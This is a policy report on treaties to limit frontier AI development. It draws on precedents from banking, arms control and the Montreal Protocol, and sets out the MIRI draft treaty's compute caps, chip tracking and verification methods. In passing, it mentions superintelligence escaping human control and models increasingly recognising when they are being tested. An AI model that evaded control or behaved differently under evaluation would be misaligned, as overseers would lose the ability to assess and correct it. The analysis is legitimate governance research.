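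In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. He had recruited couples in which the man had the virus. Doctors can already prevent a father from infecting his child by washing the sperm, so the girls did not need the treatment, and neither received quite the change he had intended. Investigators later found that he had forged ethical approval. A third child with edited genes was born the next year.

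Chinese ministry guidelines had prohibited such work since 2003 but set no specific penalty. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000) for practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited or cloned embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

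He Jiankui seems to have expected to become famous, as the pioneers of in vitro fertilisation eventually did. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the pregnancy before the announcement. Some advised him against it, but none of them stopped him or made it public. They had no obvious body to report him to. An agreement on AI could create such a body fairly cheaply and protect employees who report to it.

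The reaction probably discouraged others. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said he planned to edit embryos to prevent deafness, but did not go ahead after the health ministry called the plan premature. Commercial interest has since returned. In 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, announced it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe. One rogue scientist has so far done limited harm, to three children, but a single violation with AI could be far more serious.

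### Common capital rules for banks

Banks face a trade-off between profit and safety that resembles AI companies' trade-off between speed and safety. A bank's capital is, roughly, its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank with little capital lends more for each dollar its shareholders put in, so it earns more on that dollar in good years but fails more easily in bad ones. Banks that hold more capital lose business to banks that hold less, so if one country requires its banks to hold more, they lose business to foreign banks.

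In the 1980s, after American banks lost heavily on loans to Latin America, American regulators wanted them to hold more capital. The banks objected that Japanese competitors, which held much less capital, would take their customers. The United States and Britain agreed on a common standard in January 1987 and indicated that they might apply it to foreign banks in New York and London. Japan and other rich countries soon joined negotiations in the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and regulators, and in 1988 they agreed on a minimum level of capital.

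Under this agreement, now called Basel I, a bank needed capital equal to at least 8 percent of its loans and other assets, weighted by risk. A loan of $100 million to a company required $8 million of capital. The same amount in home mortgages had half the weight and required $4 million, and a rich country's government bonds required none. The committee has no legal power, so each country puts the rules into its own law. More than 100 countries eventually adopted Basel I, though most of them had no part in writing it.

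Average capital in the large rich countries' banks rose from 9.3 percent of risk-weighted assets in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996. But banks learned to satisfy the formula without becoming safer, for example by moving loans off their books while keeping much of the risk. Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate many of their own risk weights. Many banks that met the standards nearly failed in the crisis of 2008. When the Basel Committee asked banks in 2013 to assess the same imaginary set of loans, their estimates differed enough to move a bank's capital ratio from 10 percent to anywhere between about 8 and 12 percent. A limit on AI that let developers measure their own risk would invite the same behaviour.

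Basel III, which the committee began to introduce after the crisis, raised the requirements substantially. Concerns about competitiveness have again delayed its final part, agreed in 2017. The United States had still not adopted it by the end of 2025, and the European Union and Britain had postponed some of their own rules, partly to avoid putting their banks at a disadvantage. The common standards protected cautious competitors only while the United States, the largest financial power, was willing to apply them.

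### How often treaties achieve their aims

Case studies tend to favour famous successes and failures. In 2022 the legal scholar Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review in the journal PNAS that tried to measure the effects of treaties in general. They searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects statistically. Only 82 of these, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine in a meta-analysis, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with team member Mathieu Poirier.

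Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Some results were the opposite of those intended. For example, Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that studies linked the UN's Convention on the Rights of the Child with an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

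Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature of a treaty's design associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated among a few countries also tended to do better than those negotiated among many. Effects were larger when researchers measured them from when a treaty was signed rather than from when it later entered into force, and Poirier and Hoffman think that the negotiations themselves may change what governments do. The findings on enforcement and transparency fit the Montreal Protocol, which has a trade ban, and the Paris Agreement, which has reports but no penalties.

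The published protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* set out the comparisons by field and by enforcement in advance, so the team did not choose them after seeing the data. But treaties with strong enforcement may do better because governments accept penalties only for goals they already share. In that case, adding penalties to a treaty that nobody wants would change little. Governments also write treaties for the problems they find hardest, which can make a useful treaty look like a failure.

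Hoffman and colleagues combined the studies by converting each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the estimate is. This puts outcomes as different as child labour and trade flows on one scale. But an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 and an effect of 0.2 with a standard error of 0.1 both have a Z-statistic of 2. The combined results therefore show how clearly researchers could detect an effect, and give little idea of its size.

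Of the world's more than 250,000 treaties, researchers have measured the effects of those that produce good data, which arms agreements rarely do. The review also left out treaties between only two countries, such as SALT I and New START. Its finding about transparency is therefore weak evidence against AI inspections, which would mainly have to reassure a few rivals about one another. The review's base rate is a good reason to expect little from a large UN agreement on AI that has no penalties, but it provides almost no information about a deal between the United States and China.

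## How AI compares in scale with the technologies limited so far

Some of the technologies limited by earlier agreements were much smaller than AI. CFCs and chemical weapons, for example, cost almost nothing compared with a national economy, which is one reason to doubt that those agreements hold lessons for AI. Navies were closer to AI in scale. In 1921 Japan's navy took a larger share of national income than AI investment now takes in the United States. AI differs from the older technologies more in its value to civilians and its speed of change than in its cost.

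### Spending then and now

Amazon plans to spend $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Microsoft $170 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the total at $720 billion to $740 billion. The International Monetary Fund expects output of $32.64 trillion in the United States and about $128 trillion worldwide in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). Spending of $740 billion would equal 2.3 percent of American output, or 0.6 percent of the world's.

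The 2.3 percent figure is only a rough guide, because it includes Amazon's warehouses and data centres in other countries and leaves out every other company. Much of the money also goes on imports, as Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) points out, so AI investment adds less to American output than the ratio suggests.

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh counts AI infrastructure directly and gets higher figures. He first estimated that it would average about 2.8 percent of American GDP, which Columbia Business School describes as more than the railway boom at its peak. That comparison is doubtful, since Fortune (2026) puts the railway peak at nearly 5 percent of GDP in the early 1870s. His newer estimate is 3.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2032, including power systems, according to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026).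 AI could come close to the railway peak next year. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, expects American investment in AI infrastructure to rise from $800 billion in 2026 to $1.4 trillion in 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *US AI Infrastructure Investment Set To Surpass $1.4 Trillion Next Year* (2026). The 2027 figure would be about 4.3 percent of this year's GDP.

The figures for the older technologies are rougher still. The US Navy spent about $650 million in 1921, when the Washington conference opened, or 0.9 percent of national income. Japan's navy took about a third of the government's budget and around 3 percent of national income. These amounts cover whole fleets, including sailors' pay, so battleships alone cost less. In 1972 the United States budgeted roughly $7.5 billion for strategic nuclear forces, about 0.6 percent of GDP. The Soviet Union probably spent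 a larger share, because it kept a comparable arsenal with a much smaller economy. The United States had stopped making chemical weapons by the time it signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993. DuPont sold about $600 million worth of CFCs a year. If that was a quarter of the world market, the whole market came to $2.4 billion, or about 0.01 percent of world output.

| Technology | Annual spending as a share of income | Value of civilian use | Capable actors | Share in private hands | Pace of change | Ease of observing | Ease of copying | Substitute |
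|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 2026 | 2.3% of US GDP (four companies' capital spending) | High, in most industries | 3 leading companies, several more close behind | Nearly all | New models every few months | Data centres easy, their use hard | Trained models very easy, frontier training hard | Existing models, in part |
| Battleships, 1922 | 0.9% in the US, about 3% in Japan (whole navy) | None | 5 navies | Some shipyards, no ships | New designs every few years | Easy | Hard | Cruisers, submarines, aircraft |
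| Strategic missiles, 1972 | About 0.6% of US GDP (all strategic forces) | Small: space launches | 2 states with large arsenals | Some manufacturers, no missiles | New models every 5 to 10 years | Silos easy, warheads hard | Hard | Bombers |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | Near zero in the US | None for weapons, high for their ingredients | About 20 suspected states | Most chemical plants, no weapons | Slow: the main nerve agents were decades old | Hard | Fairly easy for a state with a chemical industry | Ordinary explosives |
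| CFCs, 1987 | About 0.01% of world output (sales) | Moderate: cooling, foam, cleaning | A few dozen factories | Nearly all outside communist countries | Slow: the same chemicals for over 50 years | Hard at factories, possible in the air | Easy | Within about 5 years |

High spending made an agreement to limit battleships more attractive, but it has the opposite effect for AI. Taxpayers paid for the battleships, so a government that stopped building them saved money. Investors are paying for AI data centres and expect a profit, so a limit would cost them money.

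OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $150 billion a year, roughly 20 times the inflation-adjusted value of the CFC market. An American industry group estimated that the goods and services that used CFCs were worth much more, about $28 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of GDP, but substitutes preserved nearly all of that value.

A limit on training more capable models would preserve some of the value of AI, since people could keep using existing models. They would lose what better models would have added while the limit lasted, and that loss could be very large if those models would have cured diseases. Existing models would also be little compensation to a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres for the next ones.

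### Telling military from civilian uses

Nearly every technology that states have limited by treaty has some civilian use, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements succeed. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains their success by two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop it, where they deploy it and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. A warship has heavy armour and large guns, and a shipyard would need a long time to turn a cargo vessel into one. But a factory that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. The harder it is to tell the uses apart, the more closely states have to inspect each other.

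The other property is integration, which is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more inspectors learn that has nothing to do with the agreement. An inspector in a drone factory might discover weaknesses in other military drones, or trade secrets about batteries and motors, while an inspector in a nuclear plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

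| Uses | Integration | What the theory predicts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Low | Few obstacles to an agreement | Long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites |
| Hard to tell apart | Low | Close inspection, which states can accept | Nuclear material, chemical weapons |
| Easy to tell apart | High | Reliance on intelligence or restricted inspections | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles |
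| Hard to tell apart | High | A "dead zone" where agreements fail | Cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology |

Vaynman and Volpe test these predictions on 24 military technologies. Because some changed over time, they count 29 cases, 5 of which fall in the dead zone. The only agreement among those 5 is the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not stop the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

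Long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In the early 1960s American satellites had found the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet Union used the same rockets and sites for missiles and for space flights. So the United States demanded inspections when it proposed a freeze in 1964, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in underground silos, while Soviet space rockets were larger and flew from well-known launch pads. The United States dropped its demand, and the two countries signed SALT I in 1972. This helps explain why satellites had not been enough in 1964, a weak point in Coe and Vaynman's account. But the Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles by then, and one case cannot show which change mattered more.

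Weapons in space became harder to limit as satellites became more useful. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence thought it could spot a weapon in orbit. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban nuclear weapons in space without any inspections. During the 1970s satellites became important to armies and businesses, and both countries developed docking technology that could be used to repair a satellite or to wreck it. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon, and the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American space systems.

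Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because a military system may run on the same chips and even the same model as a civilian one, and inspectors examining it might learn about many other weapons and products. In a 2025 chapter in the Perry World House and RAND collection, they add that AI makes other technologies harder to classify. An army could retrain a civilian drone network for war within hours, and an uncrewed cargo ship could carry missiles without looking like a warship.

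Vaynman and Volpe recommend that governments regulate what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Biden and Xi made an agreement of this kind when they promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. Vaynman and Volpe concede that states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A late response might be acceptable for a cyberattack on a power station, but it would be useless against a superintelligence that had already escaped control.

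Their later chapter also proposes an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would mark military AI with digital watermarks or run it on separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from markets. Marking or separating military AI would make weapons easier to identify and perhaps to limit later, but would do little to slow the development of more capable models.

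The evidence for an AI dead zone is also weaker than the theory's record suggests. There are only five cases, and one is motor vehicles, which governments have had little reason to limit. Vaynman and Volpe also excluded technologies that only improve other weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, but they describe AI as this kind of technology. They say that no international agreement limits the excluded technologies, but that states had little to gain from limiting them. States might have much more to gain from limiting superintelligence.

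An agreement could cover all large training runs, whatever their purpose, just as the parties to the Montreal Protocol did not have to ask whether a refrigerator was for military or civilian use. Inspectors would then have to tell forbidden training runs from permitted computing, which may be easier than telling military work from civilian work. They could still come across secrets, since a data centre that trains models may also do work for armies and banks.

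### Four reasons AI might be easier to limit

Few developers are at or near the frontier, even counting the Chinese ones. An agreement on frontier AI could therefore start with two governments, the United States and China, whereas five signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe think AI has too many capable players, including the European Union, for these two countries to control it together, and that may be true of military applications.

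Open-weight models make the small number less reassuring, because their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba have released such models. If these models trail the best American ones by less than a year, a new capability may be available to almost everyone soon after it first appears. An agreement could slow the next advance, but nobody could recall a model that thousands of people had already copied. The agreement would therefore have to restrict the publication of dangerous models as well as their training.

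The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory those chips need. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Vaynman and Volpe say that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on specialised manufacturing, and cite DeepSeek's success despite American export controls. That success shows that a developer can do well with fewer or older chips, but not that it can do without advanced chips.

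Chinese companies are working to remove this dependence. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes with older equipment. In December 2025 Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, though it had not yet produced working chips. As of late 2026, domestic production has not given Chinese developers as much compute as American ones. But the longer export controls last, the stronger China's incentive to build a supply chain that foreigners cannot monitor. An agreement that tracked chips from the factory would be easier to set up before that supply chain exists, and China would have to open its own factories to monitoring too.

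Large data centres are easy to find. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) calls AI's near-term economic footprint "strikingly physical" and lists power plants, cooling systems and network equipment alongside the chips. The largest sites need about a gigawatt of electricity, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and are visible to satellites during construction. But the same data centre can be used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions, and it is hard to tell which from outside. American intelligence had a similar problem in the early 1960s, when it could see Soviet rockets but could not tell which ones were missiles.

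As algorithms improve, the size of a data centre becomes a less reliable guide to the models it can train. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, a training run that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 900 in three years. Chinese companies' experience in 2026 also suggests that better methods can partly make up for a lack of compute. Inspectors could still find the data centres used to train the most advanced models of the day, but much smaller data centres would become able to train models that are dangerous today.

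Superintelligence would also be a shared danger, at least if it could escape everyone's control. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, gives a different reason for common concern. He doubts that AGI would let one state safely destroy another's nuclear forces, because nobody could test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and keep vital systems off networks. He worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological weapons. Neither the United States nor China would gain from that, just as neither superpower gained from the spread of nuclear weapons in the 1960s.

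### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People who write about limiting AI turn to nuclear weapons more than to any other precedent. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give three reasons: the risks are comparable, the nuclear treaties are the longest record of hostile superpowers checking on each other, and AI researchers already know the basic ideas. The second reason is the best. Many critics dispute the first, and the third makes the analogy easier to explain but not more accurate.

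They also repeat three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison pointed out in 2023. Governments developed nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, while AI is digital and advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. The point about small laboratories no longer holds for frontier AI, and neither does Shulman and Armstrong's similar point about hardware, but the point about speed still holds. Negotiators took about a year to agree on New START, even though they started from an existing treaty, and AI companies now release several models in that time.

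Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as radiation, that experts on both sides can check, while no comparable method can show that an AI system will not do something harmful later. They suggest that it may be too early for limits, and that states could begin with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation. But states do not have to predict what a model will do if their agreement limits how much compute developers may use to train it.

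This also weakens Vaynman and Volpe's case against an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. They argue that states accept nuclear inspections because these reveal little about other weapons. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure the Soviet Union that West Germany was not building a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe think AI inspectors would need access to algorithms and training data, which few states would allow. They are probably right about an agency that judged whether each model was safe or civilian, but one that only measured compute would need to see much less.

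McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the debate is sometimes too narrow. Writers already compare AI researchers with the scientists whose expertise helped shape nuclear arms control, though McNamara notes that AI researchers are closer to commercial interests than government nuclear scientists were. McNamara thinks writers have paid less attention to how the Cold War rivals managed their arms race together and reduced risks step by step. Under graduated reciprocation, an idea from that period, one side makes a small concession, announces it and waits for the other to match it. The parallel nuclear withdrawals of 1991 worked in much this way. This approach might suit AI because neither side has to wait for a treaty, though each must be able to see what the other has done.

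### Which precedent helps with which part

The naval treaties and SALT I are the best guides to limiting data centres and chips, because they covered a few states' large and expensive equipment. Navies responded to the limits by turning to cruisers, and the superpowers by putting multiple warheads on their missiles. AI developers would probably get around limits in a similar way, by putting more effort into algorithms and into getting more from models they already have.

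The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention show how inspectors can work in civilian plants. Chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, and AI companies would want similar limits. The Montreal Protocol is a better model for persuading countries to join, since it combined trade restrictions with money for reluctant countries. It also lets a majority bring deadlines forward, and a similar rule could help an AI agreement keep up with the technology. The banking rules show how governments can apply a common standard to private companies through national law, and how companies weaken that standard when they measure their own risks. The United States and the Soviet Union reached their agreement on space weapons before satellites became essential to the economy, which suggests that it is better to negotiate limits on AI early.

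Other parts of an AI agreement have no good precedent. The Kyoto Protocol came closest to limiting something that most of the economy used and that had no cheap substitute, and it failed to stop global emissions from rising. No arms treaty has covered a weapon that people can copy in minutes and send abroad over the internet. The limits in an AI agreement would also have to tighten even if nobody cheated, because better algorithms can make a training run of fixed size produce a more capable model each year. Battleship limits did not have this problem, since a 35,000-ton battleship was no more dangerous in 1932 than in 1922.

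Unlike a battleship, AI can also help develop its successors, so a small violation could grow before anyone noticed.

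## Choosing limits on AI development and checking that they are kept

Governments that want to restrain AI care most about what a system can do, but nobody can measure that reliably. Inspectors can count chips, although the count is only a rough guide to a system's capabilities. Most proposals therefore limit the inputs to AI development, above all compute, on the understanding that the limits will need revising as the technology changes.

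### What an agreement could limit

| Limit on | Pressure it relieves most | What people give up | How it becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arms race | More capable general-purpose models | Better algorithms get more from the same compute |
| Number of chips | Arms race | Wider use of existing models, as well as new ones | Each chip does more, and factories appear outside the agreement |
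| Research | Arms race, once compute is limited | Freedom to study and publish, some useful inventions | New approaches fall outside the definitions, or AI systems do the research |
| Rate of capability growth | Economic competition | Time, since benefits arrive later | Tests stop distinguishing between models |
| Dangerous capabilities | Fear of particular weapons | Usually little | Dangers appear that nobody listed |
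| Deployment | Economic competition and selection | The benefits of the banned uses | Copies spread, and developers gain more from using models internally |

A cap on training compute works much like the tonnage limits on battleships. It stops developers from gaining an advantage by outspending a rival on one huge training run, and a developer can calculate the size of a run before starting it. The European Union already puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators there depend on the developers' own figures. No one knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposed caps, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

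A limit on the number of chips would restrict the use of AI as well as its development, because the same chips are used to train new models and to run existing ones for customers. But it would give other states much more warning of a breakout. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if states dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout.

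Limits on research would keep developers from getting around a compute cap through better algorithms. But they are the most intrusive kind of limit, because they restrict what people may study and publish. Lawyers would also struggle to define the forbidden topics without covering too much or too little.

A treaty could pace AI development by limiting how fast capabilities grow. Every company could keep releasing better models, only more slowly, so none would lose its customers to a faster rival. It is hard to find a unit for measuring this growth, but states could use effective compute, which is raw compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If they let effective compute grow sixfold a year and algorithms improved threefold, developers could double their raw compute, but if algorithms improved tenfold, developers would have to cut it by 40 percent. Somebody would also have to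 measure algorithmic progress every year, and developers would have a reason to hide it.

Banning specified dangerous capabilities, such as help with making biological weapons, would usually cost developers little revenue, because few customers want them. The exception is skill at AI research, which is hard to separate from the programming skill that companies sell. Developers would still race on all other capabilities, though, and inspectors would struggle to enforce even a narrow ban. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that evaluators cannot yet put an upper bound on what a model can do and that models increasingly recognise tests. Testing also happens after the model is built, when someone may already be able to steal it.

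Limits on deployment, such as licensing only trustworthy systems, would ease selection pressure and keep careful companies from losing customers to careless ones. But a developer could still use its best model internally to build the next one, so a rival government would be just as afraid as before.

### The draft by Scher and colleagues

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They think that superintelligence could cause human extinction if developers build it before they know how to control it. The treaty would limit compute, chips and research to halt progress towards superintelligence for as long as necessary, possibly decades, while still letting people use existing AI. Scher and colleagues also published the proposal in conference proceedings in July 2026.

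The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. They would form an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. Other powers might join the council later. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and its director could change the limits for 30 days in an emergency without asking the council first. Members of the coalition could own and make AI chips under supervision, while non-members would generally be unable to buy them. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the chips, has an uncertain legal status that would complicate joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

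Under the draft, nobody may do a training run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer planning a run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it in advance, show inspectors the code and data, use only methods from an approved list, and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. Developers may use up to 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further. The technical body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

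The ceiling is low enough that the Chinese company DeepSeek could not legally train DeepSeek-V3 again. That model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training compute it takes to produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will produce stronger models with the same amount of compute.

These thresholds are easier to judge when converted into a number of chips and days of training. The usual unit is the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. It can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, and an efficient training run gets about half of that, or 10¹⁵. Sixteen H100s therefore perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second and would take about seven days to reach 10²² FLOP. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is a hundred times larger and would take the same chips about two years.

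| Number of H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The draft allows unsupervised clusters of up to 16 H100s or their equivalent. Few individuals own that many, since they cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size would have to run for about two years to reach the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a long time to keep a forbidden training run going. The large supervised sites are more worrying. A gigawatt data centre can hold roughly a million H100s, which at the same speed per chip could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the ceiling, in 12 days. If a government expelled the inspectors and began such a run, other governments would have less than two weeks to respond before it finished.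 Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips to give other governments more time to respond, but thought the benefits of using them were worth the risk if monitoring and enforcement were strong.

All clusters larger than 16 H100s would have to be in declared sites open to inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are, and owners of smaller clusters could move their chips into a supervised site and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. Under the draft, governments would have 120 days to find every such cluster. Its appendix has a more cautious timetable, in which sites above 10,000 H100s would be registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the smallest only in the second year. Most chips are in large sites, so inspectors would be watching the majority of them early on. Inspectors would also follow new chips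 from the factory to the data centre, and factories where this was impossible would have to stop making AI chips.

The research ban covers work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers train models across many scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. The closest precedent is the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.

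Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once, so they sketch six stages. The United States and China would begin by making a joint declaration and tracking the chips in their own countries. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most important systems and notify each other of large training runs. In the third stage they would negotiate the limits and test the inspections, and in the fourth the agreement would take effect. The last two stages are researching how to build superintelligence safely and, eventually, building it. But nothing slows training until the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues warn that delay makes verification harder, because chips spread and algorithms improve, so the politically easier route could produce an agreement that no longer works.

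In 2025 they thought that the draft would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately. They acknowledged that it could still fail because of a country outside the coalition, a secret state project inside the coalition, a new approach to AI that needed far fewer chips, or methods that improve a model's answers by giving it more computing time after training. If existing models could do AI research by themselves, inspectors would have to check what those models were working on, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

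That last condition has already changed. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. AI systems now do a growing share of developers' research, and Scher expects them to do a substantial share, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement takes effect. A version written today would need much stricter rules on how people use models, as well as on how they train them.

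Another flaw in the draft is that the United States and China could each block challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites, on their own territory, because the Executive Council has to approve each visit unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of that treaty's council vote to stop it. The two governments could perhaps give up their veto, because the draft already protects them by limiting challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country.

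### Counting the chips

Verification begins with declarations, in which each state lists its data centres and the chips in them. Inspectors need to compare these lists with other evidence to detect violations, and omitting a site is itself a violation. Governments could start making declarations now. The United States briefly required reports on large training runs and computing clusters under a 2023 executive order, which it revoked in January 2025. Declarations reveal little about how AI models work, but a list of data centre locations would help an enemy choose targets in a war.

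Chip tracking is a way to check the declared numbers. Researchers at Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Even one percent of those could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours if they were connected and as fast as H100s.

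New chips are easier to follow because so few factories make them. Ansari, who rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how ready they are, thinks that a registry of chips needs some engineering but no fundamental research, as does checking a chip's location by timing its replies to computers in known places. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. A network of these computers might cost less than $1 million over several years. Registries would expose commercial information about who buys which chips, while location checks need to reveal only roughly where a chip is. However, existing chips would need new software for location checks, and their security might not withstand a determined government.

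American export controls offer a chance to practise verification. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists checks that the United States could make on American chips sold abroad, and suggests that these checks could later help to verify an AI agreement. They range from relatively established methods, such as video inspections of data centres, to new ones, such as asking a buyer to return a chip at short notice.

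Inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in a data centre, installing cameras and seals, and making sure that no chips leave. The International Atomic Energy Agency already has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities, and American nuclear power plants have had resident inspectors since 1978. Ansari notes that physical inspections take a lot of labour and cannot alone provide continuous monitoring, though resident inspectors and cameras would help with that. Inspectors would see a site's equipment and layout, and might learn about its military customers. Scher and colleagues would allow less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security, but rivals would worry most about those sites.

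### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors cannot tell from a chip count whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a survey of verification methods, describes a form of accounting that could settle this. The operator records what every chip did, and inspectors verify as much of the record as they can. The operator must then show that the unverified chip time is too short to train a forbidden model.

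A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,700 chip-days on H100s. A data centre with 1,000 of these chips has 30,000 chip-days in a month, so to rule out a hidden run of this size, inspectors would have to verify at least 61 percent of its work. With 10,000 chips they would have to verify 96 percent, and with 100,000 chips 99.6 percent. The actual requirement is stricter, because a developer could combine unverified time from several sites or months.

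The least intrusive way to verify the records is to measure a site's electricity use and network traffic. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training from such measurements with 95 percent accuracy at cooperative sites, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to avoid detection. Inspectors could make a stronger check by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. This could expose the operator's code, data and models unless inspectors used computers that both governments trusted. There is not yet a data centre that both the United States and China trust for this purpose.

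Scher and Thiergart are especially hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips have to exchange large amounts of data during training, but a chip that answers questions in text sends out very little. A data centre with fast connections inside small groups of chips and slow ones between groups could therefore serve customers but not train large models efficiently. Inspectors would need to examine the equipment but not the code, and Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only minor changes to existing technology. Ansari has more doubts, because newer training methods need much less communication. Start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns) across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the trend makes this check less reliable each year.

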